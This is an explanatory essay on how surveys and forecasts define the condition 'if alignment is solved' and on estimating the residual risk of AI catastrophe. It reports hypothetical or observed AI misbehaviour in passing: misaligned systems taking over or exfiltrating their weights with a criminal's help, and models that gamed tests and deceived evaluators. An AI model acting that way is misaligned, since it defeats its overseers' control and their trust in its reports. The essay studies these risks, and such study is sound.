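# What "if alignment is solved" means in surveys and forecasts of AI risk

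## The question and the numbers it produces

Some published estimates of the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe are conditional on a solution to the alignment problem, the technical problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. These estimates come from surveys of AI researchers, forecasting tournaments, prediction markets, and breakdowns in which a single researcher splits a total risk into parts. Most don't contain the words "if alignment is solved" but use a similar phrase. Question writers rarely define that phrase, so two respondents who both answer 10% may be imagining quite different situations.

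The condition, S, is the "if" part of such a question, and D is the catastrophe. The residual risk, P(D | S), is the probability of D given S, or the danger that would remain if the technical problem were solved. A reading is the state of the world that a respondent takes S to describe. Readings range from someone having a working alignment method, even if nobody uses it, to every AI system that could cause a catastrophe being aligned.

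### Alignment

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by over 100 experts, defines alignment in its glossary as the propensity of an AI model or system to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Under that definition, the humans may be developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. The choice affects the risk that remains once alignment is solved, because a system aligned with its developer would help that developer seize a government if asked, while a system aligned with society presumably would not.

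*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) uses a narrower technical sense, in which an AI system is aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want. This sense, called intent alignment, leaves open whether what they want is good. The paper separates the technical question of how to give a system certain goals from the ethical question of which goals it should have. A respondent who hears "alignment is solved" may take it to mean that only the technical question has been answered, or that both have.

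Some writers doubt that "solved" can apply to alignment at all. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) makes three claims. First, human values do not define a single target, because they differ between groups, change over time and shift under the influence of AI itself. Second, even if the target were fixed, nobody could in general certify that a complex system will meet it across open-ended conditions of use. Third, systems that are each aligned can still cause harm together, through competition and feedback between them and the institutions around them. Großmann grants that the computational results behind the second claim concern worst cases, and that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. The argument is therefore against a guarantee for all conditions, and forecasters could still assign probabilities to weaker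 senses of "solved".

### Catastrophe and its causes

Estimates also differ in how bad an event has to be before it counts. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind, uses "severe harm" to mean incidents consequential enough to harm humanity significantly. An existential catastrophe is a good deal worse. Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, describes it as humanity irreversibly losing its long-term potential. Extinction, the death of every human being, is one way for that to happen. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody can ever overthrow is another, and it could leave billions of people alive, as could a takeover in which AI systems come to govern the world against human wishes. Because extinction is only one kind of existential catastrophe, a person's probability of extinction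 can never exceed their probability of existential catastrophe. Two forecasters who seem to disagree about D may therefore only be using different thresholds.

As for causes, writers usually separate misaligned systems, human misuse, the concentration of power in few hands, and war and other failures of society. Shah and colleagues draw the lines by asking where the fault lies:

- Misuse: a user instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's intent, as when a hacker gets its help in attacking critical infrastructure.
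- Misalignment: the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend.
- Mistakes: the system does not know that its action will do harm. An AI agent running a power grid might overload a line without knowing that the line needed maintenance.
- Structural risks: harm arises from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems, and no change to one system's alignment would have prevented it.

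These areas overlap, as Shah and colleagues warn. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy its parameters out of the company's computers, which would be both misalignment and misuse. The international report instead uses three categories, which IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* lists as malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic risks. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), "loss of control" generally means takeover by capable, misaligned systems, though works that use the phrase tend not to define "control".

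Some authors define "misuse" more broadly than others. For Shah and colleagues, the misuser acts against the developer's intent, so a company that turned its own obedient system on its own government would fall outside the definition. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung include that case, because they worry that whoever controls a very powerful aligned system could subjugate everyone else. Martin's definition is broader still and covers every catastrophe caused mainly by human decisions, including wars fought with aligned AI, stable totalitarianism, and a slow decay in which society grows fragile without any single disaster. A forecaster who puts "5% on misuse" could be using any of these three definitions.

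### Conditional probability

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing among only the cases where another thing is true. Suppose a commuter keeps a record of 100 winter mornings. The train was late on 15 of the 20 mornings when it snowed and on 8 of the other 80. This record gives three probabilities that are not interchangeable. The probability of a late train given snow is 15/20, or 75%. The probability of a late train on any morning is 23/100, or 23%. The probability that it had snowed, given that the train was late, is 15/23, or about 65%.

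In symbols, P(D | S) = P(D and S) / P(S), which is defined only if P(S) is above zero. If Großmann has persuaded a respondent that a complete solution is impossible, that respondent has no residual risk to report on the strictest reading of S, and must be using a weaker reading if they give a number.

Every case either meets the condition or does not, so the overall probability splits into two parts:

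P(D) = P(D | S) × P(S) + P(D | not S) × P(not S)

For the trains this gives 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.23, as it should. An invented forecaster gives alignment a 40% chance of being solved, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 15% if it is solved and 30% if it is not. Her overall estimate of the risk is then 0.15 × 0.4 + 0.30 × 0.6 = 0.24, or 24%.

### Why people want the residual risk

The identity shows how much each kind of work could reduce the overall risk on her numbers. If technical research raised the chance of a solution from 40% to 60% and nothing else changed, the overall risk would fall from 24% to 21%. Work on treaties, institutions and defences that halved the residual risk, from 15% to 7.5%, would also lower the total by three percentage points. It would probably lower it somewhat more, because defences against war and misuse also help where alignment remains unsolved. Technical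 success on its own could never bring her total below 15%. In general, the gain from making a solution more likely depends on the gap between P(D | not S) and P(D | S), so a forecaster who sees no gap has no reason, on these grounds, to fund alignment research. These calculations assume that the two conditional risks stay fixed as P(S) changes, which may not be true.

The size of the gap is disputed. Großmann quotes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants AI development halted, as saying that the halt should last until the alignment problem has been solved. He takes this to mean that development could then safely resume, which would be sensible only if the risk remaining after alignment is solved were low. Not all supporters of a halt write as if it would be. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025)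 lists power concentration, human misuse and mass unemployment among the problems that would need attention during a halt, even presuming that alignment is solved quickly.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that alignment can increase the risk of people misusing AI. Someone who wants to set up a dictatorship with an AI system's help needs one that reliably carries out the plan, which a misaligned system will not do. They think many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse while lowering the risk of takeover. They also hold that some approaches could in principle avoid this tradeoff, and that its size depends on context and needs empirical study. If they are right, subtracting takeover risk from an estimate does not give the risk that remains after alignment is solved, because solving alignment can increase the other risks.

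One could reply to such worries that alignment was only meant to prevent catastrophes, not lesser harms. Großmann answers that this assumes people can tell in advance which risks are catastrophic, when small changes in a complex society can cross thresholds that nobody foresaw. That is a fair reason to keep the estimate of residual risk above zero, but it doesn't help determine whether the estimate should be 1% or 30%, which matters when dividing a budget.

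### Four questions that pass for one

Figures that get quoted as "the risk if alignment is solved" often answer some other question. The invented forecaster can show how far apart the answers lie. Imagine her beliefs as 100 equally likely futures:

| Outcome | Alignment solved | Not solved | All futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by AI systems | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| War, misuse or another catastrophe | 4 | 6 | 10 |
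| No catastrophe | 34 | 42 | 76 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The two takeovers in the "solved" column are possible because she takes S to mean that somebody has a method, and in those futures a careless developer does not use it. She also believes that more safety research would have prevented seven of the 12 takeovers in the "not solved" column, but not the other five.

| Kind of question | Invented sentence | Calculation |
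|---|---|---|
| True conditional | "If alignment is solved, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 15%." | 6 of 40 |
| Attribution | "There is a 7% chance of an AI catastrophe as a result of too little safety research." | 7 of 100 |
| Division of causes | "Given that an AI catastrophe has happened, there is a 42% chance that the cause was something other than takeover." | 10 of 24 |
| Remainder | "She puts the total at 24% and takeover at 14%, so 10% is left once alignment is solved." | 24% − 14% |

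Only the true conditional is the residual risk.

An attribution counts the catastrophes with a particular cause across all futures, whether or not alignment is solved, so the forecaster must judge what would have happened without that cause. Subtracting it from the total does not give the residual risk. Here 24% minus 7% leaves 17%, which still includes the five takeovers that more research would not have stopped. "Too little safety research" also differs from "alignment unsolved", since a well-funded field can fail.

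In a division of causes, the forecaster assumes a catastrophe happens and assigns each cause a share of the blame. The 42% doesn't measure how likely a catastrophe is, since someone who put the total risk at one in a million could give the same share. Reading it as a residual risk is like confusing the chance that it snowed, given that a train was late, with the chance that a train is late when it snows. Multiplying the share by the forecaster's total risk gives 10%, which is the probability of a catastrophe from other causes, whether or not anyone solves alignment.

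The remainder often comes from a reader's subtraction rather than from the forecaster. It equals the residual risk if takeover cannot happen once alignment is solved and other catastrophes are equally likely with or without a solution. In the invented case, other catastrophes are equally likely either way (4 of 40 and 6 of 60), but takeover remains possible after a solution, so the remainder is five points too low. With real forecasters, the second assumption is also doubtful. An early takeover can prevent a later war, and aligned systems may make misuse easier; both would put the remainder below the residual risk. Aligned systems might instead help governments keep the peace, which would have the opposite effect.

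Some published estimates are remainders. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, a contest entry on artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that matches or surpasses people at nearly all cognitive tasks), starts with a total risk of about 12%, subtracts about 6% for loss of control, and assigns the remaining 6% to other AGI catastrophes. Both estimates are conditional on somebody developing AGI by 2070, but the subtraction does not assume that alignment has been solved.

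Anyone who wants to use one of these numbers first needs to know what the respondent counted as solved, and then whether the condition is learned (treated as news that changes beliefs about everything connected with it) or stipulated (imposed on the world while all else stays as it was). The next step is to read the exact wording of the survey item, market rule or breakdown to see which of the four questions was asked. Only then can two figures be compared, or pooled by a mean, a median or some other rule. Where the wording leaves the condition open, someone needs to write a better question.

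## Working out what counts as "solved"

Respondents can interpret "alignment is solved" in at least four ways. These interpretations differ in who uses a working method, how many systems are actually aligned, and whether the definition already includes a good future.

### Four readings

- Method known: somebody has a working method for aligning highly capable AI, whether or not anyone uses it.
- Method applied by the leader: the leading developer also uses the method in its most capable systems.
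- All powerful systems aligned: every AI system able to cause a catastrophe is in fact aligned.
- Good outcome built in: "solved" already implies that the future goes well, so the residual risk is close to zero by definition.

Hardly any danger goes away just because an alignment method exists. A careless developer can skip it, a careful one may find that it takes too much time or computing power to use in the middle of a race, and a rival may never get hold of it. In *Max Harms's Shortform*, Harms grants that careful training could make a system somewhat robust in situations unlike those it trained on, but asks whether anyone will do it. He thinks pessimists like himself differ from more hopeful writers largely in how incompetent they expect people to be. The worry that people won't use a method raises the residual risk if "solved" means only that the method is known. For a respondent who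 also requires developers to use it, the same worry lowers P(S) instead.

If only the leading AI company applies an alignment method, its own systems are no longer a likely source of takeover, but the company in second place may still release something dangerous. If all powerful systems are aligned, takeover by a misaligned system is impossible. People can still misuse obedient systems or use them to seize power or fight wars. Even if every system obeys, humans could also gradually lose influence as companies, courts and ministries hand more decisions to AI systems that do each job better.

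A definition with a "good outcome built in" is easy to spot when it mentions the outcome outright. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe several "survival stories", or ways for humanity to live through the arrival of AI. *What are the odds?* (2025) presents them as four layers of protection: a scientific barrier stops AI from becoming extremely powerful, humanity bans the research, alignment works, or people detect and disable dangerous systems in time. The alignment layer holds when extremely powerful systems "do not destroy humanity, because their goals prevent them from doing so". If this layer holds, the probability that AI destroys humanity is zero, whatever the evidence. The definition suits a list of ways to survive, but it can't be used to estimate how dangerous the world would be after a technical success. It also guarantees only survival, so a worldwide dictatorship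 would satisfy it, and a respondent whose D includes dictatorship could still give a number above zero.

A calculation can also contain this assumption without stating it. One argument in online discussions of AI risk is that if humanity survives, its AI was probably aligned, because survival is certain with alignment and unlikely without it. Suppose alignment has a 30% chance and survival without it a 10% chance. Then the probability that AI was misaligned, given survival, is 0.07/0.37, or about 19%. If aligned AI leaves only a 70% chance of survival, that probability rises to 0.07/0.28, or 25%. The result depends partly on the assumption that alignment guarantees survival, which needs its own argument unless "alignment" simply means survival.

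| Route to catastrophe | Method known | Method applied by the leader | All powerful systems aligned | Good outcome built in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A careless developer skips the method | Open | Open, except at the leader | Closed | Closed |
| The method costs too much to use | Open | Open, except at the leader | Closed | Closed |
| Rivals don't have the method | Open | Open | Closed | Closed |
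| People misuse obedient systems | Open | Open | Open if "aligned" means obedient to users | Closed |
| Those in charge of AI seize power | Open | Open | Open if "aligned" means obedient to them | Closed |
| War | Open | Open | Open | Closed |
| Slow loss of human influence | Open | Open | Open | Closed |

A reader can apply the table to a question by checking, for each row, whether a world with that catastrophe could still satisfy the question's exact wording. "Suppose researchers find a way to align advanced AI" leaves every row open, because people might not use the method. "Suppose advanced AI systems are aligned" seems to rule out the first three rows, although a respondent may be thinking only of the leading company's systems. "Suppose humanity succeeds at alignment" could belong in any column. When the wording leaves a row open, each respondent has to interpret it for themselves, and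 an average of their answers mixes those interpretations.

### Alignment by luck

Alignment could be "solved" in the sense that every powerful system is aligned, even if the leader has not applied a method and nobody knows one in any useful sense. Ordinary training could, by luck, produce harmless goals without anyone knowing why it did or whether it would do so again.

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem? (Notes)*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) requires the developers' systems to have the right properties, but doesn't require anyone to know that they do, or why. Other writers think this knowledge matters. *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose* criticizes existing plans for safe superintelligence for falling short of the standards people expect in spaceflight, civil engineering and surgery. A survey respondent who agrees may think that if AI does turn out aligned,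 luck will have played a large part.

A respondent who counts alignment reached by luck might consistently give a 20% chance that anyone finds a method and a 30% chance that all powerful systems end up aligned. If luck were excluded, those numbers would be inconsistent, because all powerful systems could end up aligned only if someone had found a method. P(S) could then only fall or stay the same from one column of the table to the next. The residual risk would not necessarily fall too, since alignment may make misuse easier, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue.

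### Whose wishes, which systems, and whether they exist

Once the reading is settled, the most important remaining question is whose wishes the AI follows. Alignment with operators leaves the rows for misuse and seizure of power open, while alignment with humanity's values should close them, provided the system recognises would-be tyrants. A third target is reflective values, meaning what people would want after long and careful thought. Choosing this target comes close to assuming a good outcome, because a system that understood those values perfectly and acted on them would be unlikely to choose a bad future.

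Companies have a commercial incentive to build AI that does what its operators want. They can collect examples of good poems and working code, and customers will pay for a system that produces them. It is much harder to assemble training examples of a just society, or to find a customer for one. Respondents who picture the kind of alignment that companies are most likely to achieve may therefore be picturing AI that follows its operators' wishes. By contrast, Cappelen and colleagues describe a scenario in which humanity survives because people align AI with human values, and a respondent with that scenario in mind should worry less about misuse.

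The condition may also not specify how capable the AI is. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which its author adapted from a document for colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, still calls most current language models "pretty well aligned". Both can be true if the unsolved part concerns later, more capable systems. *Alignment is not solved* shows how quickly impressions of existing models can change. Its author, also at Anthropic, grew nervous in 2025 after seeing models that gamed their tests, lied and deceived evaluators, and wrote an internal memo about it that "didn't age well". Respondents who judge by current systems could therefore read the same condition differently a year apart.

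*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, but that this improvement has not kept up with the harm they could do if they failed, so better behaviour may not be enough. A method good enough for an office assistant might be far too unreliable for a system that runs an army. It might also work on the first superintelligent system but fail on the successor that system helps design. A question about "the first AGI" therefore sets a much weaker condition than one about every later generation.

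Finally, the question may leave open whether powerful AI exists. If nobody builds any, "all powerful systems are aligned" is true only because there are no such systems. This is a second way the boxes can differ, since no leader has applied anything. It also lowers the residual risk if respondents include those worlds, because AI that doesn't exist can't cause a catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues keep a halt in AI progress separate from alignment, and a survey writer can do the same by adding "and somebody has built such systems" to the condition.

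### Carlsmith's definition

*What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (Carlsmith, 2025), published six months after the notes, gives one of the fullest definitions of "solved" and sets four requirements. Carlsmith is writing about superintelligence, which he defines as AI vastly better than any human expert at basically every cognitive task where such superiority is possible.

- Safety: no "loss of control" has happened, meaning that AI systems seeking power against the intentions of their users and designers have not become the dominant actors on the planet.
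- Benefits: some people have access to the main benefits of superintelligence, such as cures for diseases.
- Creation: somebody has built superintelligent AI agents, systems that act in pursuit of goals.
- Elicitation: people have become able to get those agents' main beneficial capabilities out of them safely, with performance as good as if the agents were trying their best.

These conditions separate solving the problem from two other ways of not failing. People avoid the problem if they never build superintelligent agents, and so far they haven't built any. They handle it if they build the agents and keep control but can't safely use the agents' main capabilities, perhaps because they dare to use them only for mathematics. Carlsmith thinks both options are worth considering, even if they mean giving up some benefits.

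He requires only access to the benefits, so a totalitarian regime that could cure cancer but chooses to oppress people instead still meets the condition. The agents don't need good motives either. In the notes, he accepts that people might only ever control their superintelligent systems, without getting them to share human values. Someone who reserves "aligned" for systems that behave well without heavy confinement would call that successful control and consider alignment unsolved.

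Carlsmith's idea of failure excludes several catastrophes. If a doomsday cult builds an AI to destroy the world and it tries to, the AI has done what its designers intended, so it hasn't gone rogue. The same is true of an AI general that invades a neighbouring country on a dictator's orders. If people freely hand over so much power that AI systems end up running civilisation, that isn't loss of control either, though he agrees it could be bad. These cases belong in the table's rows for misuse, seizure of power, war and slow loss of influence.

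Takeover remains possible as well, because his safety condition looks only at what has happened so far. One actor could solve the problem when a rogue system is already loose, or when more reckless actors hold most of the power. Its method might also be too slow or expensive to keep up with an ongoing race. Carlsmith says plainly that a solution in his sense is not enough to prevent loss of control, even in the near term. He names five stricter standards that he chose not to build in:

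- Near-term safety: no loss of control for roughly the first few decades after superintelligence arrives.
- Permanent safety: no loss of control ever.
- Safety at all scales: developers can go on safely to the most powerful agents that physics and technology permit.
- Fully competitive safety: they can do so while keeping pace with extremely incautious rivals.
- Complete alignment: the systems fully share the values that people would endorse after ideal reflection.

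One reason is that he regards aligning a superintelligence and deciding what to do with it as separate jobs. He also expects whoever has safe superintelligent help to use it on the remaining problems.

The definition fits best under "method applied by the leader", but the successful actor need not be the leader, and nothing in that column requires that no loss of control has happened yet. The notes are stricter about rivals, requiring a method competitive enough that no other actor causes a takeover by building less safe systems. That would rule out the case in the third row of the table. The essay requires the same competitiveness but allows a takeover to follow soon after the solution. A respondent who used "Carlsmith's definition" would have to say which version they meant and how long a period after the solution it covered.

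### Obedient systems in many hands

Some people who work on alignment fear that catastrophe could follow technical success. In their scenario, the people in charge of the first AGI projects build systems that take orders, because they like power and trust their own values, and because obedience seems easier to train than goodness and lets them correct mistakes. Unless capabilities jump very suddenly, the first such system can't simply stop everyone else from building one, so its owners would have to sabotage rival projects and then police the world for new ones. They might not dare to try, and if they did, they might fail or provoke a nuclear war.

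Systems able to improve themselves therefore spread to more and more owners. Eventually one owner orders a system to hide, gather strength and attack before anyone else does. This resembles a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the others, even though all would do better if everyone cooperated. The first attack may be decisive, leaving no second round in which to punish the attacker.

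Critics argue that if the first attacker can win so decisively, the first owner should have been able to use the same advantage to stop the spread. The reply is that this might have been possible but so bloody that the owners put it off until it was bloodier still. Others note that nine countries hold nuclear weapons and have not destroyed one another, though nine is a small number and the fear is about a growing number of owners. Superhuman advisers might also warn every owner that the race would end in disaster and help them cooperate. Outside biology, it is far from clear that attack has such an advantage over defence.

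I would not infer a probability from this scenario, which depends heavily on how fast capabilities grow and how many people get them. But it is compatible with every column of the table except "good outcome built in", as long as "aligned" means obedient to operators. If the AI could refuse an order to attack, the last step of the argument would fail. A respondent who takes the scenario seriously might therefore estimate a high residual risk if AI is aligned with its operators, and a much lower one if it is aligned with humanity.

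### Does "solved" have a yes-or-no answer?

One objection to the whole condition is that alignment isn't either solved or unsolved. Engineers can judge a Moon mission by whether the rocket gets there, without deciding before launch whether they have "solved rocket alignment". On this view, a better measure for AI might be the share of AI-controlled resources that ends up serving human purposes, with more weight on more important systems.

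*Why "Solving Alignment" Is Likely a Category Mistake* adds that people, AI systems and their surroundings will all keep changing, so the work of keeping them aligned will never end. It compares a final solution to a single paper that brings permanent marital bliss. A commenter on the post is more hopeful that a solution is possible in principle, but gives a 70% probability that companies are wrong to treat alignment as purely a machine-learning problem. A company might therefore announce that it has solved alignment while its critics disagree.

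This is a good objection to leaving "solved" undefined, but a weaker one to yes-or-no conditions in general. Rocket engineers ask what could still kill the crew if the guidance system works, and they can do so because they have defined "works". If they instead assumed that the rocket arrives safely, they would rule out the accidents they want to know about. Similarly, replacing "alignment is solved" with "AI goes well" would build the good outcome into the condition.

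The share of resources that AI systems "end up" devoting to human purposes is more informative about how fully alignment has been solved, and a survey could ask for the risk at 50%, 90% and 99%. But a dictator's purposes are human purposes, so tyranny would be possible even at 100%. A misaligned 1% might be harmless if the world had good defences, but fatal if a single engineered virus could kill everybody. The share is also partly an outcome, known only after most of the danger has passed, so it seems better suited to describing how the future went than to defining "solved" in a question about the remaining risk.

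A forecast could also be conditional on what people do instead of on whether they succeed. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's view that existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% given political will for international coordination and significant investment in safety. Those conditions are easier to observe than a solution, at least once someone has defined "significant". But they measure effort, so the 7% still includes cases where the effort fails. The same article quotes alignment researcher Jan Leike as saying that a solvable problem isn't necessarily a solved one.

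I think there is a good case for keeping a yes-or-no condition if it describes a definite state, such as "every developer able to build superintelligence uses a method that prevents its systems from seeking power against orders". The state need not be permanent, and the question writer can set a date and a threshold. Respondents then consider one set of worlds, whereas a sliding scale would require a separate estimate at each point.

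Developers may not be able to tell whether alignment has been solved. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* predicts that a plan to use weaker AI systems to align stronger ones will, by default, end in "a fairly ambiguous situation", in which developers must either gamble on deployment or block it. So "alignment is solved" is a different condition from "developers believe that alignment is solved". The second includes cases where developers are wrong, and in some of those cases they release the system because they believe it is aligned.

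## Telling whether the condition is learned or stipulated

Two people can agree on what "solved" means and still give different estimates of the remaining risk, because one treats the condition as learned and the other treats it as stipulated. The first takes the solution as evidence about the world. She reasons that if alignment has been solved, the problem was probably easier than people feared, or developers had more time, or the world was more careful than it looks today. Any of these would also be good news about the remaining dangers. The second person adds a solution to the world he already expects, without changing anything that came before it.

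In the commuter example, if the commuter learns that the platform staff are wearing heavy coats, a late train is more likely, because the coats are a sign of snow. Stipulating that the staff wear heavy coats is like handing the coats out on a mild morning, which would not delay the trains.

Her answer is the ordinary conditional probability, P(D | S). His is P(D | do(S)), where do(S) means that an outside intervention makes S true regardless of the rest of the world. The intervention leaves the causes of S unchanged, and the consequences of S follow as usual.

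### The careful-world example

Suppose both respondents take "solved" to mean that somebody has a working method. They also agree that the world may turn out careful, with developers who take their time and governments that cooperate, or careless. Their shared beliefs, as 100 equally likely futures, are:

| | Careful world | Careless world |
|---|---|---|
| Futures | 30 | 70 |
| Chance that alignment is solved | 80% | 30% |
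| Futures with a solution | 24 | 21 |
| Risk of catastrophe given a solution | 5% | 25% |

Write C for a careful world. A solution arrives in 45 futures, and 24 of those are careful, so learning of a solution raises the probability of a careful world from 0.3 to 24/45, or about 0.53. The first respondent weights the two risks by these new probabilities:

P(D | S) = P(D | S, C) × P(C | S) + P(D | S, not C) × P(not C | S)
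= 0.05 × 0.53 + 0.25 × 0.47 ≈ 0.14

The second respondent keeps the original probabilities, because a solution from outside is no evidence of care:

P(D | do(S)) = P(D | S, C) × P(C) + P(D | S, not C) × P(not C)
= 0.05 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.19

So they report 14% and 19% even though they agree on everything in the table. His formula is valid only if carefulness is the only thing that affects both the solution and the catastrophe, and if the solution doesn't change how careful the world is. If other things also affected both, he would have to average over those too.

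Stipulation gets harder on stricter readings of "solved". It is easy to imagine somebody publishing an alignment method in a world of careless developers, but harder to imagine that every powerful system there is aligned, because those developers must somehow have come to use the method. Perhaps using it took so little money and effort that nobody had a reason to skip it, or perhaps a government forced them to use it. The remaining risk of misuse or dictatorship could differ a lot between these two cases, so anyone who stipulates this condition in a question should also specify how it came about.

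### When the news is bad

Learning of a solution can also raise the residual risk. Suppose a question asks about 2050, and a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that very capable AI will exist by then. She thinks researchers would find it hard to develop an alignment method without such AI to test it on, so she puts the chance of a solution at 40% if very capable AI exists and 10% if it doesn't. Given a solution, she puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% with very capable AI, mostly from misuse, and 2% without it.

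Of her 100 futures, 25 contain a solution, and 20 of those also contain very capable AI. If she learns that alignment is solved, the chance of very capable AI therefore rises from 50% to 80%, and the residual risk is 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.02, or about 16%. If she instead stipulates a solution, the chance of very capable AI stays at 50% and the risk is 11%.

Adding "and somebody has built such systems" to the condition removes this gap, because she would then answer 20% whether the condition is learned or stipulated, but it leaves the gap due to carefulness. She also needs to decide whether very capable AI leads to the solution or results from it. If developers would wait for an alignment method before building, a stipulated solution would lead to more building, and her 11% would be too low.

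### What the wording settles

Readers can take "if alignment is solved" as either a learned or a stipulated condition. "Given that", "conditional on" and "in worlds where" suggest a learned condition. "Suppose somebody published a working method tomorrow, and everything else were as you expect" stipulates one. Some survey writers make clear which they mean. A commenter on *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) quotes another survey's question about a world without further safety work by certain communities, but with "no other important changes between this counterfactual world and our world".

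Survey respondents lose nothing by ignoring cues about how to read the condition, but traders in a conditional prediction market can lose money. In a prediction market, people buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as an estimate of its probability. A conditional market refunds every bet unless another event, the condition, happens first. Traders therefore gain or lose money only if the condition comes true, and their results also depend on everything that tends to come with it, so they have a reason to treat the condition as news.

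*Prediction market does not imply causation* (Dynomight, 2022) gives a real example. Traders put the chance of a nuclear launch in combat that year at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and related markets implied 5.4% if it didn't. The obvious explanation is that a no-fly zone would lead to clashes between NATO and Russian planes. Another is that a declaration would reveal that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people had thought, and such leaders might take other dangerous steps, such as sending tanks. Dynomight thinks the obvious explanation is probably right, but the prices alone can't confirm it. The leaders' temperament is a confounder, a common cause of the condition and the outcome, as carefulness is in the alignment example.

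Better-informed traders would not remove the problem. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015) imagines an election between two candidates in which everybody knows that the winner has no effect on the risk of a nuclear attack, which is 2/7 whoever the voters choose. But whether a foreign dictator stays in power is related to both the election and the attack, so the risk is 1/3 in the futures where one candidate wins and 1/4 where the other does. Perfectly informed traders would still price the contracts at those values.

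A common cause can also make a condition both more likely to be met and more effective when it is. In *Conditional prediction markets are evidential, not causal* (philh, 2024), a president considers a law that would raise the chance of some outcome from 5% to either 8% or 10%, with equal probability. He commissions a study and signs the law only if it finds the larger effect. The outcome then has a 10% chance given that the law passes, but passing the law without the study would give only a 9% chance. Similarly, if researchers mostly solve alignment in worlds where the problem is easy, the methods they find there may also be robust and easy to apply, and so leave less risk than a method imposed on a world where the problem is hard.

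### Whether markets can avoid the problem

The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999 that organisations use conditional markets to choose between policies, an idea he later called futarchy when applied to government. He calls the gap "decision selection bias", and his slides for a 2002 talk, *Conditional Markets*, already list it among the potential problems. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson describes a board that knows more than traders do about how a company would fare with and without its chief executive. If the board acts on that knowledge, the prices can favour keeping him even when the traders' own information favours dismissal. Hanson designed this example as a worst case and thinks such reversals are rare.

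He argues that the gap appears only when the decision is based on information that the prices don't reflect. Organisers can avoid this by letting the market decide or letting the decision-makers trade, and by making it clear to everyone when the decision will be made.

In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), Dynomight replies that putting the market in charge doesn't help by itself. In one example, a market chooses which of two coins to flip. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The market flips the coin with the higher price and refunds traders in the other. Coin A is the better choice because it is more likely to land heads, but a trader should pay more for B. If other people discover that B always lands heads, its price will rise and she will win, and if they discover that it always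 lands tails, its price will fall and she will get a refund.

Somebody then ran this market on Manifold, a prediction site, with the truth about coin B due to come out a day before the market closed. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that the price of B rose to 90%. It accepts the result but compares it to gerrymandering, a real abuse that careful design can limit. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson also agrees that the price was badly biased. He blames the fact that information came out after traders set the price but before the decision, and he advises avoiding that order.

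Nobody can follow this advice for a question about alignment, because no board decides on a set day whether alignment is solved. Years of information about how hard the problem is and how carefully developers behave will come out between the forecast and any solution, and those facts will affect both whether alignment is solved and how dangerous the world is afterwards. A market conditional on solved alignment would therefore be open to the bias that both sides describe, whoever is right about company boards.

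Both writers accept that deciding at random would fix the problem, since a coin toss has no causes in common with the outcome. *No, Futarchy Doesn't Have This EDT Flaw* suggests deciding at random 0.1% of the time and refunding all bets the rest of the time, when the organisers would be free to use the prices. A commenter objects that this works only for actions by people who agree to take part. Someone worried about a lawsuit from Apple can't make Apple sue at random, and nobody can decide at random whether alignment gets solved.

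*Mantic Monday* (Scott Alexander, 2026) proposes a different fix for conditional markets on elections. A second set of markets would predict the conditional prices on the day before the vote, when traders will already know most of what might have influenced it. In his example, an oil discovery would help both the economy and the Republicans. Ordinary conditional markets then put the Democrats' advantage in economic growth at about 1.4 percentage points, when the true effect of their policies is 3. The second set gives the correct figure. Alexander grants that causes traders still don't know about on the last day could distort the result.

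Unlike an election, alignment has no set date on which the outcome will be known, but a forecaster can do the same arithmetic by hand. She estimates the residual risk in each kind of world and weights each estimate by how likely that world is today, which is how the second respondent reached 19%. Anders_H gives the same formula for markets but doubts that it is practical there, because the number of markets grows exponentially with the number of common causes and people may disagree about which causes matter. Asking one survey respondent for a handful of numbers is much easier, although people could still disagree about the causes.

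### Forecasters and funders

A forecaster should use the learned condition because, unlike the stipulated one, it combines correctly with P(S) to give the total risk and can be tested against events. It also suits a government planning what to do after it learns that alignment has been solved.

A funder deciding whether to pay for alignment research wants to know what a solution would change. Suppose that, without a solution, the risk of catastrophe is 15% in the careful world and 45% in the careless one. The two kinds of condition then give different pictures of what a solution is worth:

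| Condition | Risk if solved | Risk if not solved | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 14.3% | 41.7% | 27.4 points |
| Stipulated | 19% | 36% | 17 points |

The learned difference is more than 50% larger than the stipulated one because it includes some of the benefits that come from living in a careful world rather than from the solution. A funder who relied on it would overrate alignment research compared with work that makes the world more careful. On these numbers, the total risk across futures with and without a solution is 7% in a careful world and 39% in a careless one.

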